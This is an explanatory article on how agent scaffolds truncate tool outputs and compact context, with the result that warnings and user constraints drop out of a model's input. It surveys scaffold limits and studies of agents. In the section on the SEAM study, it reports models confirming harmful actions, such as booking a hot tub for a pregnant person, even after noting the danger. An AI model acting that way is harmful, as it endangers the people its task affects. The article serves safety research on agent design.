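# How Truncation and Context Compaction Remove Warnings from an AI Agent's Input

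## How text reaches an agent's model, and where it can be lost

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by repeatedly calling a large language model and running the actions the model requests, such as reading a file, searching the web or executing a command. The model takes in text, and in some products images, and produces text. The software around it, the scaffold, does everything else. It runs the tools, records the session and assembles the input that the model reads before each step. Many papers and companies call the scaffold the harness. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes its coding agent Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

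The design of the scaffold determines what information about the task reaches the model. Scaffolds truncate long command outputs, delete or summarize earlier parts of a session, and carry only selected notes into the next one. Each of these steps can remove a warning, such as a user's order not to delete anything yet, or a notice in a log that a command does more damage than its name suggests. An agent that then runs the command looks reckless, but the warning may have been missing from its model's input at that moment. Further training will not fix failures of this kind, because a model cannot follow a warning it does not receive.

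### The agent loop

Very different agents share one basic cycle. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold combines the user's request with standing instructions and sends the result to the model. The model either writes a final reply or requests a tool call by naming a tool and the arguments to run it with. If it requests a tool, the scaffold runs it, appends the tool output (the text that the command, file read or search returns) to the earlier input, and calls the model again with the longer input. The cycle repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool, and control returns to the user. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

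In *Context Compaction Theory*, Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) describe a short Codex session in which a user asks for a fix to a type error in a file. On the first call, the model reads the request and the standing instructions, and asks to run a command that prints the file. On the second call, the input also includes the model's first reply and the file's contents. The model finds the fault on line 42 and requests a patch. On the third call, it reads all of this again, along with confirmation of the patch, and asks to run the tests. The test output pushes the input past the size at which Codex shortens it. Before the fourth call, the scaffold has to remove something, which could be the user's goal, the diagnosis or the details of the failed tests, and the model continues without it.

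A model keeps nothing from one call to the next. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the interface through which developers call Claude is stateless, so the developer sends the whole conversation with every request. Developers can even include replies that Claude never wrote, and the model will continue from them as if they were its own. A newer feature, still in beta, lets Anthropic's servers hold a conversation for a short time, so that later requests carry only the new messages. The model still depends on the stored text, which is now kept on another machine. Bolin reports that Codex sends complete requests each time, partly to serve customers who do not want OpenAI to store their data.

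The user's own words make up only a small part of what the scaffold sends. The input usually begins with the system prompt, a fixed block of instructions that describes the model's role and working rules. The scaffold sends it again with every call, and for Codex it runs to several hundred lines. Project rule files, saved notes and descriptions of the available tools follow. According to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), the company removed more than 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt for its newest models and measured no loss on its coding evaluations. Some of the strong guidance in the older prompt was there to prevent accidents such as deleted files, and a coding evaluation would not necessarily detect a change in how the agent treats warnings.

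### Why scaffolds shorten the input

Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call. Recent Claude models have a window of 1 million tokens and most older ones 200,000, according to Anthropic's *Context windows*. The system prompt, the tool descriptions, the whole conversation, all tool outputs and the reply the model is about to write count toward the limit. If the input alone exceeds the window, the server rejects the request with an error, so a scaffold that never removed text would stop working partway through a long task. In practice, scaffolds start removing text somewhat below the limit.

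Cost is their second reason. Suppose every tool call adds 5,000 tokens to the input. After a hundred calls, the input is 500,000 tokens long, but the model has processed about 25 million tokens in total because it processes all the earlier text again on each call. Bolin acknowledges that the volume of data sent over a Codex conversation grows with the square of its length. OpenAI and Anthropic both reduce this cost with caching, which reuses the computation for the unchanged part of the input, but cached text still takes up room in the context window.

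Models also recall details less accurately as their input grows, an effect that engineers call context rot.

A scaffold could keep the full history and write a fresh summary from it before each call, so that nothing was permanently lost. Tirmazi and colleagues calculated the cost for an 800,000-token session on Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's large models. Reading the history costs 8 dollars and writing a 100,000-token summary costs 5, and the writing alone takes about 26 minutes. This is too expensive and slow to do for every request, so deployed agents such as Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI keep the shortened text and build each new summary on the previous one. The full transcript usually remains on disk, but the model no longer reads it.

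### Four points of loss

Tracing a single warning shows where text can be lost. Suppose a user asks an agent to get a failed deployment running again. The agent prints the deployment log, which is several thousand lines long, and a line somewhere in the middle warns that the reset command also wipes the backup. About forty steps later, the model has tried the gentler repairs and is considering a reset.

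The line may never have reached the model. Some scaffolds truncate tool outputs, capping the size of each one and cutting whatever exceeds the cap, often keeping the beginning, or the beginning and the end. Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, measured this in an agent they built to find the causes of faults in Linux kernel traces, which are detailed records of an operating system's activity. Over 720 runs, their scaffold cut 3,827 of 11,189 tool results, about a third, before the model read them. The largest input in any of those runs filled only 5.75 percent of the window. A bigger window would not have prevented these cuts, because the cap applied to each result separately. They studied evidence about faults, with one scaffold and one model, so the one-third figure is weak evidence of how often warnings disappear from deployment logs. The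 mechanism is more likely to apply there, because a cut by position removes warnings as readily as progress messages. Sehgal and colleagues add that an ordinary run log records only what the scaffold delivered, so someone who reviews the session afterwards may find no trace of the missing line.

If the line did arrive, the scaffold may have removed it in the forty steps since. Shortening a session in this way is called compaction, and it takes two main forms. In clearing, the scaffold deletes old tool outputs and leaves a placeholder. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a version that edits the conversation before it reaches Claude. In summarization, a model call replaces the session with a shorter account of it. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from September 2025, recommends clearing as one of the safest forms of compaction, arguing that an agent has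 little reason to look at an old raw result again. In this case the agent does need to see the deployment log again, because the notice about the backup, which has no bearing on its work at step five, is the most important line in the file by step forty-five. The guide also warns that aggressive compaction can lose "subtle but critical context whose importance only becomes apparent later".

Tirmazi and colleagues build this difficulty into their definition of the problem, treating compaction as a game in which one side must choose what to keep, within a fixed budget, before it learns what the other side will ask. A summarizer is in that position when it condenses the log with no indication that a reset will come up. They analyze a single compaction, which they call the most favorable case for the agent, since each later compaction works on the previous one's output and can only discard more.

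The task may also run past the end of a session. A new session in Claude Code starts with an empty conversation, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, and what the agent learned before carries over only through saved notes. At the start, Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the notes file that the agent writes for itself, whichever comes first. If the model never wrote down the notice about the backup, the new session won't have it. A notice on line 230 of the file would be left out of the starting input. The notice can also be lost when one agent gives part of its work to another and gets back only a short report.

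Finally, the model may request the reset even when the complete line is in its input. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar failure in 600 scenarios where an agent operates a desktop computer. In one, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for Mei. One page gives the hot tub's temperature as 40 °C, and another records that Mei is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. A group of open-weight and commercial models confirmed harmful bookings of this kind in 17.5 to 91.6 percent of runs, depending on the model and on whether it reasoned at length first. They had nearly always opened the decisive page. Several often noted the conflict in their reasoning and then confirmed the booking; one DeepSeek model did this in more than 80 percent of its harmful runs. The five configurations of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models tested did harm in at most 3.6 percent of runs,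 though three of the five kept the rate low partly by also leaving much of the harmless work undone.

The scaffold may have played a part even here. In SEAM, it sent the model the current screenshot and the two before it, but not the model's reasoning from earlier steps. A fact the model had read five screens earlier was therefore missing from its input unless the model had mentioned it in a reply, and a conflict it noticed early in its reasoning may have been gone by the time it confirmed. The results show that opening a page does not guarantee safe conduct, but they do not give a clean count of the cases in which a model had all the facts in its input and ignored them.

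Losing a caution through truncation, compaction or the selection of notes is a problem of scaffold design, while failing to act on a caution that is present is a problem of the model. This is true even though a model usually writes the summaries and notes, because the scaffold's designers choose when it writes them, under which instructions and at what length, and the model that later acts receives only the result. To determine which problem occurred in a particular accident, an investigator needs to check whether the caution was in the exact input of the call in which the model requested the harmful command.

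### Warnings and constraints

A caution can be a warning or a constraint. A warning is a caution that the agent finds in its environment and that nobody addressed to it, such as the notice in the deployment log. A constraint is a stated limit from a user or operator on how the agent may do the task, such as "do not delete until I confirm".

A constraint in a user's message normally enters the model's input whole, while a warning in a tool output may be truncated before the model sees it. Clearing can also remove warnings, because it deletes old tool outputs and leaves the user's messages alone. Summaries can lose both. Anthropic tells users of Claude Code that a summary may lose detailed instructions from early in the conversation, and advises them to put lasting rules in a project file. According to Anthropic's *Context window*, Claude Code reloads the main project file after each compaction.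 Rules that apply only to certain folders enter the conversation when the agent opens a matching file, and compaction summarizes them away with the rest of the conversation.

The model may also give the two kinds of caution different weight when both are present. Codex attaches a role to each message, ranking system messages highest and users' messages above the model's own. A user's constraint has the rank of a user message, while a line in a log is just part of a command's output. Zhou and colleagues wrote one sentence that stated the danger and put it either in the user's instruction or in an email that the agent read on screen. The sentence stopped the agents far more often when it was in the instruction, where it reduced harmful actions by the general-purpose open-weight and commercial models to between 1.1 and 22 percent of runs. In both places the sentence stated a fact and forbade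 nothing, so the comparison isolates the effect of where the model reads a caution and who states it. A direct prohibition might work even better. In a further test, they replaced the safety limits with budget limits and found that facts on screen generally had little influence on the agents' actions, though safety facts had somewhat more than budget facts.

Most experiments on lost cautions so far use constraints, and their results may not hold for warnings. A test that starts with a user's prohibition leaves out truncation and clearing, so it probably understates how often a scaffold removes a warning. But a lost warning may be easier to recover, because the agent can print a deployment log again, whereas a prohibition that a user typed once may exist only in a transcript that the model no longer reads.

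## How scaffolds cut long tool outputs

Truncation is the first point where text can be lost. Scaffolds usually cut a tool output with a few lines of code that count characters, lines or tokens, regardless of what the text means. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* defines Codex's limit as the token budget for storing each tool output in the session history, so a summary that a model writes fifty steps later is based on the shortened text.

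### Cutting rules

Suppose a deployment log has 1,800 lines of 50 characters each, 90,000 characters in all, with a warning on line 900.

Under the simplest rule, the scaffold passes on the start of the output, up to its limit, and discards the rest. A more careful version stops at the end of the last line that fits. The small open-source agent *oxi-agent 0.8.1* does this, and leaves a partial line only if the first line exceeds the limit.

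Other rules keep the end of the output. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an open-source agent with a tool that returns the last 100 lines of a background process's output. For the example log, this would be 5,000 characters and would omit line 900.

Several coding agents keep both ends and remove the middle. When OpenDev reads a file of more than 30,000 characters, it keeps the first 10,000 and the last 10,000 and puts a marker between them. In the example, the model would receive 200 lines from each end. OpenDev also removes the middle of shell output that exceeds the same 30,000-character limit. Another small agent, *sofos 0.2.9*, returns text unchanged if it fits the limit. Otherwise it splits the limit between the start and end of the text and joins the two pieces around a marker that gives the amount removed.

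Cutting by characters can split a sentence. If a log reads "Do not run the reset command before exporting the backup" and the tail begins at "run", the model reads an instruction to reset before exporting. Cutting by whole lines prevents this. *koda-core 0.3.1*, another small agent, keeps outputs of up to 50 lines whole and cuts longer ones to their first 20 and last 20 lines. It keeps only 40 of the example log's 1,800 lines.

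A scaffold can also save the whole output to disk and give the model only an excerpt. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, Claude Code does this when a successful command prints more than about 30,000 characters. The model receives the path of the saved file and a short preview from the start of the output, and can read or search the file. zhanghandong, a developer who published an analysis of Claude Code's code, reports that the preview is the first 2,000 bytes, cut back to the last line break unless that would discard more than half of them.

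When a command fails and its output exceeds about 10,000 characters, the model receives an excerpt of about that size from the head and tail, with no file containing the full output. Claude Code takes the excerpt from a read-back window, which holds 30,000 characters of the output by default, and the reference does not specify which 30,000. If the window covers the start of the log, the excerpt's "tail" ends at line 600, and both the warning and the error that stopped the deployment are missing. To see the rest, the agent may have to run the command again, which is risky for a deployment.

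Earlier versions of Claude Code cut the middle out of long shell outputs, according to an older edition of Anthropic's *Claude Code settings*. For successful commands, newer versions initially leave the end of the log out of the model's input but save a copy the agent can search.

### The odds for a warning at a random position

OpenDev's rule for file reads keeps 20,000 of the example log's 90,000 characters. If the warning is equally likely to be anywhere in the log, it reaches the model with probability 20/90, about 22 percent. In general, when a scaffold truncates an output of N characters to its first h and last t characters, the probability is (h + t)/N. A 100-character warning has to fit entirely inside one of the two kept pieces, which lowers the probability only slightly, from 22.2 to 22.0 percent.

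The amount of text that survives is fixed, so the agent is less likely to see a warning as the output grows. If it reruns a command with a verbose flag and the log doubles in length, its chance of seeing the warning halves. OpenDev's rule also has a sharp threshold, keeping a 30,000-character file whole but cutting a third of the text from a file one character longer.

A warning is more likely to survive truncation if the log repeats it. If the same warning appears at three independent places, and each copy has a 2/9 chance of surviving, the agent sees at least one copy with probability 1 − (7/9)³, or 53 percent. Compilers may print a deprecation notice dozens of times, while a warning that a command wipes the backup may appear only once.

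### Limits in named scaffolds

Codex used to keep at most 256 lines or 10 KiB of a tool output, whichever was smaller, and cut the rest from the middle (Vaughan, 2026, *Agents Don't Paginate*). The example log would have reached the 10 KiB limit first, and a random warning in it would have had an 11 percent chance of surviving. Users asked for a larger limit, measured in tokens, that they could set themselves. OpenAI's sample configuration now shows 12,000 tokens per tool output, or about 48,000 characters at four characters per token, and Codex uses a default for the model if the user sets nothing. One limit used to cover both shell commands and outside services, but Codex v0.152.0 lets users set a separate limit for each tool that connects through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to other software (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI v0.152.0 Stable*). An operator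 can now give a tool that returns deployment logs a higher limit than the others.

According to *TurnCost* (Kumar, 2026), SWE-agent, an academic coding agent, has a far higher default limit of 100,000 characters. It would pass on the whole example log.

Sehgal and colleagues read the truncation code in current releases of seven packages that developers use to build agents: langchain-core, langchain, smolagents, openai-agents, autogen-agentchat, pyautogen and crewai. They found two general-purpose truncation methods, both of which cut by position. smolagents removes the middle of any tool output over 20,000 characters, and langchain-core keeps only the first 500 characters of serialized tool output. Three of the packages do not truncate tool output at all, so long outputs remain until something later shortens the session. One truncates only its own tracing data. The only method they found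 that respects the output's structure is in a shell component, which cuts by whole lines and reports the cut.

The survey does not name the function that contains the 500-character slice, so the figure is weak evidence about what LangChain agents see at each step. The median tool output in the runs that Kumar analyzed was 118 to 286 tokens. A 500-character limit is roughly 125 tokens, so applying it to everything a model reads would cut about half of ordinary outputs or more and badly impair most agents built on LangChain. The slice probably covers a narrower case, such as preparing a transcript for another purpose.

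The table shows the results of the random-position calculation for the 90,000-character example log. The calculation assumes that each scaffold keeps as much of the log as its limit allows and, for Codex, that the user has chosen the sample value.

| Scaffold and output | Limit | What the model receives above the limit | Chance that a random warning arrives | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, successful command | About 30,000 characters | File path and a preview of the start | About 2%, with the full text on disk | Anthropic, zhanghandong |
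| Claude Code, failed command | About 10,000 characters | Excerpt from head and tail, no file | About 11% | Anthropic |
| Codex CLI, any tool | Set by user or model default; 12,000 tokens in the sample | Text with the middle removed | About 53% | OpenAI |
| OpenDev, file read | 30,000 characters | First and last 10,000 characters | 22% | Bui |
| SWE-agent | 100,000 characters | Truncated text | 100%, since no cut occurs | Kumar |
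| smolagents | 20,000 characters | Text with the middle removed | About 22% | Sehgal and colleagues |
| langchain-core, scope unclear | 500 characters | First 500 characters | 0.6% | Sehgal and colleagues |

Users can also change the wrong setting. A user might raise Claude Code's BASH_MAX_OUTPUT_LENGTH variable to show the model more of a long log, but this enlarges only the read-back window. The model still receives a successful output over the inline limit as a path and a preview unless the user changes a newer setting, bashOutputMaxChars.

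### Where programs print their warnings

An error usually stops the program, so its message ends up among the last lines of the output. A warning lets the program continue, so later output pushes its message further from the end. The designers of cutting rules mostly have errors in mind. According to comments in koda-core's code, it keeps the tail for final results, exit codes and summary lines, and the rule copies how developers read logs, scanning the top and then jumping to the bottom. Hematite's *truncation.rs*, which adapts Codex's middle cut for another small agent, is meant to preserve headers and exit codes.

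Package managers often print their most serious warnings early. Before apt, the package manager of Debian and Ubuntu, changes anything, it lists the packages it will remove and adds a warning if any of them are essential to the system. A long installation log follows, so a scaffold that keeps only the end of the output would delete the list and any warning. Keeping the start works better for apt. npm, which installs JavaScript packages, prints deprecation notices near the start and a count of known vulnerabilities at the end, so keeping both ends works reasonably well.

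Warnings in build output are harder to keep. A compiler prints a warning when it reaches the file in question, so in a build of several hundred files most warnings are somewhere in the middle, where no rule based on position reliably keeps them. If the full output is saved, the agent can find them by searching for the word "warning", provided it thinks to search. Some tools make warnings easier to find by repeating them. Gradle, which builds Java projects, adds a line near the end when a build has used features due for removal.

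Truncation is more likely to remove a database client's warnings when the job is large. psql, PostgreSQL's command-line client, prints a notice beside the statement that caused it, so when dropping a table also drops the objects that depend on it, the notice appears just before the confirmation. The output of a single command is too short to be cut. In a migration script with hundreds of statements, the notice is likely to fall in the middle, where a head-and-tail rule removes it. The statement has already run by the time the notice appears, so the notice can prevent harm only if the script can still undo the change. MySQL's client normally prints only the number of warnings, and the user has to enter another command to read them, so the warning text is missing even from output that hasn't been cut.

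The scaffold can also move warnings before it cuts. Many programs write warnings to an error stream, which is separate from their normal output. Sample code in Anthropic's guide to its shell tool puts the entire error stream after the normal output, so even a warning printed in the program's first second comes after all the normal output. A rule that keeps the tail would probably keep that warning, but a head-only rule would delete it before any normal output.

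### Cuts through structured data

Many tools return JSON, a text format that stores data in named fields, often containing long lists. Programs usually write these fields in the same order, so cutting results at a fixed length usually deletes the same fields. Sehgal and colleagues' agent kept the first 6,000 characters of each result. On a recording from a real deployment of 21 containers, the packages in which services run, one tool returned 33,370 characters. The model received 30 of the 118 records in the first list and none of the 128 records in a later one. Across the 742 calls in their main evaluation that returned these lists, one field reached the model in 99.3 percent of calls and another in 4.7 percent. Reversing the order of the fields, without changing their content, made the cut delete the list that had previously been kept.

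The order of the fields can determine whether a warning survives truncation. Suppose a database service returns its rows first and a field called "warnings" last. A rule that keeps only the head deletes the warnings from every long response, so their chance of surviving drops from 22 percent to zero. Short responses, including those a developer is likely to test with, still show the field. A head-and-tail rule would keep the warnings and delete whichever fields were in the middle.

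In every result that the scaffold shortened, the cut also removed the closing brackets, so the text was no longer valid JSON. Another program would reject it with an error, but a model reads it anyway and may take a missing field to mean that there was nothing to report.

The repaired scaffold cuts by whole rows and keeps every field. When the team replayed 864 recorded results through both rules, the old rule broke every result over the limit and the new one broke none. A warning in a dropped row is still lost, but the model's input still shows that the list exists.

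### Quieter limits

Besides the main cap, scaffolds set smaller limits on particular tools. OpenDev reads at most 2,000 lines of a file by default and cuts any line longer than 2,000 characters. The line limit protects the model from minified code, but some programs write each log entry as one long line of JSON, and the limit cuts any warning late in such a line, even if the file is short. Searches return at most 50 matches, so an agent that searches a large project for "do not delete" may receive 50 irrelevant matches and miss the one that applies to its task.

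In Claude Code, a file name search returns at most 100 files, sorted by modification time. A text search returns only the names of matching files unless the model sets it to return the matching lines, so a search for "warning" can find the right file without showing the warning.

The tool that fetches web pages cuts large pages to a fixed length, then has a small, fast model answer a question about what remains. For most fetches, Claude receives only that answer, not the page. Anthropic calls this "lossy by design" and cautions that a result reporting no mention of something may only mean that the question did not cover it. An agent that asks for a command's syntax may therefore never see the same page's warning against using the command in production.

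Some scaffolds remove warnings by category. After OpenDev edits a file, it collects diagnostics from a language server, a program that checks code as it changes, and appends up to 20 of them to the tool output. It includes only errors and drops anything the server labels a warning or a hint, to reduce what Bui calls context noise. Claude Code's equivalent, which requires the user to install a plugin for the language, reports both type errors and warnings. Most diagnostics labeled as warnings concern style or unused code, so OpenDev's filter usually saves space without losing much of importance. But it also deletes the occasional serious warning wherever it appears in the output, while a cut by position removes only the warnings in the section it cuts.

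### Markers

The marker a scaffold leaves in place of missing text is often the model's only sign of a cut. Markers differ in how much they help the agent recover that text.

Codex's older marker gave the number of lines omitted and the total, or the number of bytes removed when the byte limit applied. The change *Move shell to use truncate_text (#6842)* replaced it with a count of tokens removed. A model told that the scaffold omitted 1,400 of 1,800 lines can work out roughly which lines to request, but a token count gives it only the size of the gap. For scripts in which the model calls several tools at once, a later change, *Add model-controlled truncation for code mode results (#14258)*, made the scaffold also report the original token count and let the model set the limit, which defaults to 10,000 tokens. Hematite puts the total number of lines above the shortened text but does not give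 the number removed.

Claude Code's notice for a saved output gives the original size and the path of the full copy. When a file is too long to read at once, its Read tool returns the first page with a "PARTIAL view" notice that shows how much of the file was returned and how to read the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 and older models must read a file before they edit it, and a read that returns this notice does not meet that requirement. Newer models can edit some files without reading them.

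Some markers include advice, such as to search for a narrower pattern. In the runs that Kumar examined, agents narrowed their next query more often after a marker with advice than after one without it.

None of these markers describes the removed text. A gap of 70,000 characters looks the same whether it contained progress messages or the notice about the backup, so the model has to decide whether to retrieve the missing text based on the size of the gap and its task. It has the least reason to do so when the output starts normally and its final line reports success.

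## How often cuts matter and whether agents recover

A cut does harm when it removes something the agent needs and the agent never recovers it. Researchers have measured both the removal and the recovery of facts needed to reach an answer. There is almost no direct evidence for warnings, so conclusions about them rest partly on inference from those results.

### How often scaffolds cut

Measured truncation rates differ widely. The kernel-trace scaffold that Sehgal and colleagues studied cut about a third of its tool outputs. Kumar looked for truncation markers in 600 published runs of two coding agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands, each paired with two open-weight models. The markers appeared in 518 of 56,164 tool outputs, or 0.92 percent.

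The caps explain some of the gap, since SWE-agent's is about 17 times as large as the kernel-trace scaffold's. The tools also differ. SWE-agent's tools return one region of a file or the result of one test, so few outputs come near any limit. In all four pairings of agent and model, nine out of ten outputs were shorter than about 1,260 tokens. Sehgal's agent relied on tools that list every process or container, so their outputs grow with the system under study. In the team's replay of recorded outputs, the old rule broke half of the process listings, 43 percent of the outputs of the agent's own analyses and 1 percent of the small summaries. The team counted only 2.5 percent of all calls in that sample as affected, a far smaller share than in the main evaluation, so a developer who spot-checked a few would probably have seen nothing wrong.

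A low rate per output can still mean a cut in most sessions. Kumar's 518 markers appeared in 367 of the 600 runs, or 61 percent. The true share may be higher, because the collection left out runs that reached their step limit, which would include any run where the agent reread a long log until it ran out of steps.

Kumar's count also misses losses that leave no marker. Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, describes a research assistant for a historical archive whose date search returned at most 20 documents and printed "Found 20 document(s)". The archive held 4,772 documents for 1920. Another tool in the same system printed "Searched the FULL text" after reading at most the first million characters. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of 15 tools in a collection called ToolUniverse, found 38 cases of missing data or fields, more than of any other problem.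 The cases are illustrations, so they do not give a rate. These losses happen in the tool or the code around it, before the scaffold applies its own limit.

Many cuts probably remove nothing the agent would have used. In the runs analyzed in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026), agents later used only 27 percent of the tokens in their tool outputs, and they never used 36 percent of the outputs. A line counted as used if the agent later referred to a value in it, such as a file path or a number. This is a reasonable test for facts, but a line that reads "do not run this in production" contains no such value, so it could count as unused even if the agent read and obeyed it. Removing everything classed as unused might therefore remove warnings too.

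### What the cuts cost a diagnostic agent

In the 720 kernel-trace runs, the agent was more accurate on faults whose evidence usually reached the model. If a fault started a new process during the recording, the evidence was in an early list that nearly always reached the model, and the agent scored between 40 and 55 out of 60. If the faulty container was already running, the evidence was in a later list that the cut nearly always deleted, and the agent scored between 0 and 24 out of 60. This difference does not show that the cut caused the wrong answers, because the two groups of faults may differ in difficulty for other reasons. The team's repair does not show it either, because they added two new analysis tools at the same time.

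In a controlled experiment of 145 runs, Sehgal and colleagues started from the repaired scaffold and put back one defect at a time, keeping the agent, model, tools and task the same. They wrote down their predictions before each batch. The recordings came from a coding agent working under resource limits, and the team knew the culprit in each. A run counted as correct only if the agent named the culprit in its answer field. An earlier scorer had accepted any mention of the culprit and credited one configuration with 14 correct runs out of 15, compared with 2 under the stricter rule.

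The results for faults that started a new process were as follows. All figures except the number of correct runs are medians.

| Scaffold | Correct runs | Tool calls | Outputs cut per run | Computations | Findings per computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired | 14 of 15 | 53 | 0 | 18 | 0.61 |
| Cut put back | 15 of 15 | 68 | 27 | 32 | 0.34 |
| Cut put back, field order reversed | 15 of 15 | 76 | 30 | 36 | 0.31 |
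| Field order reversed, no cut | 10 of 10 | 48 | 0 | 16 | 0.61 |

The cut made the agent do more work but did not reduce its number of correct answers. Tool calls rose by 28 percent with the original field order and 43 percent with the reversed order, and the agent ran about twice as many computations to record the same 11 findings. Input tokens rose by 5 and 14 percent, respectively. Reversing the fields without cutting anything did not add work, so the cut caused the extra work.

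Sehgal and colleagues had expected accuracy to fall when they reversed the fields, because the reversal moved the culprit into the part that the scaffold deleted. In the transcripts, the culprit was missing from every listing the model received, but the agent still named it in all 15 runs. The culprit was the busiest process in the recording, with 14 percent of all kernel events, so it appeared in the first rows of every sorted table that the agent computed for itself, and those rows survived the cut. The team then narrowed their prediction: a cut produces wrong answers only when the agent has no other way to find the answer, and it causes extra work before it causes errors.

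They then tried a harder case, the recording of the 21-container deployment. The slowed service was one of five Java containers that each accounted for about 1.4 percent of kernel events, so it did not stand out in a sorted table. The agent identified the service in 3 of 6 runs with the repaired scaffold and in none of 5 runs with the cut. Each of those 5 runs received between 10 and 14 broken outputs.

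The difference is in the direction the narrower prediction implies, but it is weak evidence. If the cut had no effect and 3 of the 11 runs would have succeeded anyway, all 3 would land in the repaired group about 12 percent of the time (20 of the 165 ways to choose them). All 11 runs used the same recording, and the 3 failures with the repaired scaffold had causes unrelated to lost data. Three earlier attempts to show a loss of accuracy failed because the agent could not solve those cases even with the repair. Sehgal and colleagues leave open how much of the split in the 720 runs the cut explains.

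### Whether agents go back for the missing text

Kumar also recorded what the coding agents did right after each of the 518 cuts. In 468 cases the marker came with guidance, such as a suggestion to narrow the query with a text search. The agent's next action narrowed the query in 76.9 percent of these cases, and only one agent ended its run at that point. The other 50 markers came without guidance, and agents narrowed the query after 22 of them (44.0 percent). No agent repeated the same command.

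Chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large, even with only 50 unguided cuts. But the guidance wasn't randomly assigned, so the guided and unguided cuts may have come from different commands, and some agents may have had more reason to look again than others. The figures also cover only the next step. An agent that narrowed its query may not have found the missing text, and one that moved on may have come back later or already had what it needed.

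According to Bui, OpenDev fits its recovery message to the agent's tools. If the agent can hand work to a helper agent, the message suggests having the helper search the saved file. Otherwise, it suggests searching the file in pieces. This avoids a common failure in which an agent attempts a recovery that its tools do not allow.

Agents are much less likely to recover cut text when they have another source for the answer. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) gave agents 158 multiple-choice questions to answer with a chemistry simulator. In one condition, the scaffold saved the simulator's report to a file and gave the model an index of its sections with line numbers. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 read none of the report in 42 to 60 percent of runs, compared with about 10 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In most runs, the GPT models instead read a smaller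 file they had asked the simulator to write, which gave the same result with more digits. They often cut off the extra digits instead of rounding and so picked a wrong option.

The loss came from how the scaffold delivered the report. Zhang and colleagues stopped GPT-5.2 after its first successful simulation, then continued the same run both with the index and with the report in the model's input. Accuracy was 9.4 percentage points lower with the index. Telling the model that the report was the authoritative source cut the share of unread reports to below 2 percent. Telling it to round correctly made almost no difference.

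Agents may look again mainly when they still lack something, which would help reconcile these results with Kumar's. A coding agent whose file listing stops before the function it wants has an unfinished task and a hint about how to continue. The chemistry agent already had a number that seemed to answer the question. This is a conjecture, since the two studies used different models and tools.

Other work suggests that agents often leave text unread once a scaffold moves it out of the input. Zhang and colleagues cite a study by Petrova, Mazniak and State, which found that agents rarely ask for the rest of an overlong tool response. Zhang's and Sehgal's teams both cite *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) for a similar finding about outputs held in external storage. That study tested three sizes of the Nemotron-3 model and one Mistral model on two coding benchmarks,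 so the finding may not carry over to the strongest commercial models. Sehgal's team gave their own agent a way to request further pages, but every output in the deployment test fit on the first page, so the agent never needed it.

### Truncation flags and missing records

In *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?*, Khan and T (2026) tested how well a truncation flag signals the loss of decisive text. They used Laya, a small model that answers multiple-choice questions about a text in a single pass. By default, Laya reads at most 512 tokens and drops the end of anything longer, and the software around it sets a flag whenever this happens. They built long documents in which they knew the position of the one decisive passage, and tested the model with several window sizes.

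The flag appeared in every case in which the decisive passage was gone, but in two thirds of the flagged requests the whole passage was still visible. These false alarms occur because the flag depends only on the length of the text, which would also be true in ordinary use. Their share would be different, since it follows from how Khan and T built the documents. When the flag appears, they recommend reading the text again with a larger window instead of simply rejecting the answer.

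The model's confidence was a poor guide to whether the passage had been cut. A version trained on long documents answered 68 percent of questions correctly when the passage was visible and 27 percent when it was cut, about the rate of guessing, but its average confidence fell only from 0.87 to 0.82. A system that accepted only answers with a confidence of at least 0.9 would still have accepted 59 percent of the answers given without the passage, and 65 percent of those were wrong. Laya is not an agent and cannot fetch missing text, so these figures don't measure recovery.

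Experiments can fail for lack of the same information. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) compares scaffolds on coding tasks, and one of its tests reduced the cap on tool outputs from 100,000 to 30,000 bytes. The test covered 12 tasks, with one run each for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The August version reported that cost and token use had not changed and concluded that the cap did not explain why one scaffold cost more than another. The September revision withdrew this conclusion and called the test an inconclusive pilot.

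Part of the original argument rested on an error in how the software counted cached tokens. Besides using a different cap, the test took place on a different day from the main runs, with fewer runs in parallel. The estimates were also imprecise. For Opus, the change in cost per run could have been anything from a 19 percent saving to a 6 percent increase, and for GPT-5.5 from a 20 percent saving to a 53 percent increase.

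The most basic problem was that Arjmandi could not show that the lower cap had ever cut anything. The archive kept only a preview of up to 2,000 characters for each of nearly 8,000 tool outputs, so Arjmandi could not tell which had been longer than 30,000 bytes. Very few may have been, because the lower cap is about 7,500 tokens at four characters per token, several times the length of nine tenths of the outputs Kumar measured. Arjmandi recommends that any test of a truncation setting record the raw length of each output and whether the scaffold cut it. Without that record, an unchanged result could mean either that truncation is harmless or that none took place.

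### Why a missing warning differs from a missing answer

The argument from here on is reasoning, because the studies above measured answers, costs and queries, not whether agents obeyed warnings.

An agent can notice that an answer it needs is missing. If the deployment log breaks off before the error message, the agent still has to explain the failure, so it searches the log or runs another command. If the cut removes the notice about the backup, the task looks the same as if the log had contained no warning. The agent has no reason to search for one, and the reset command still looks like a reasonable repair.

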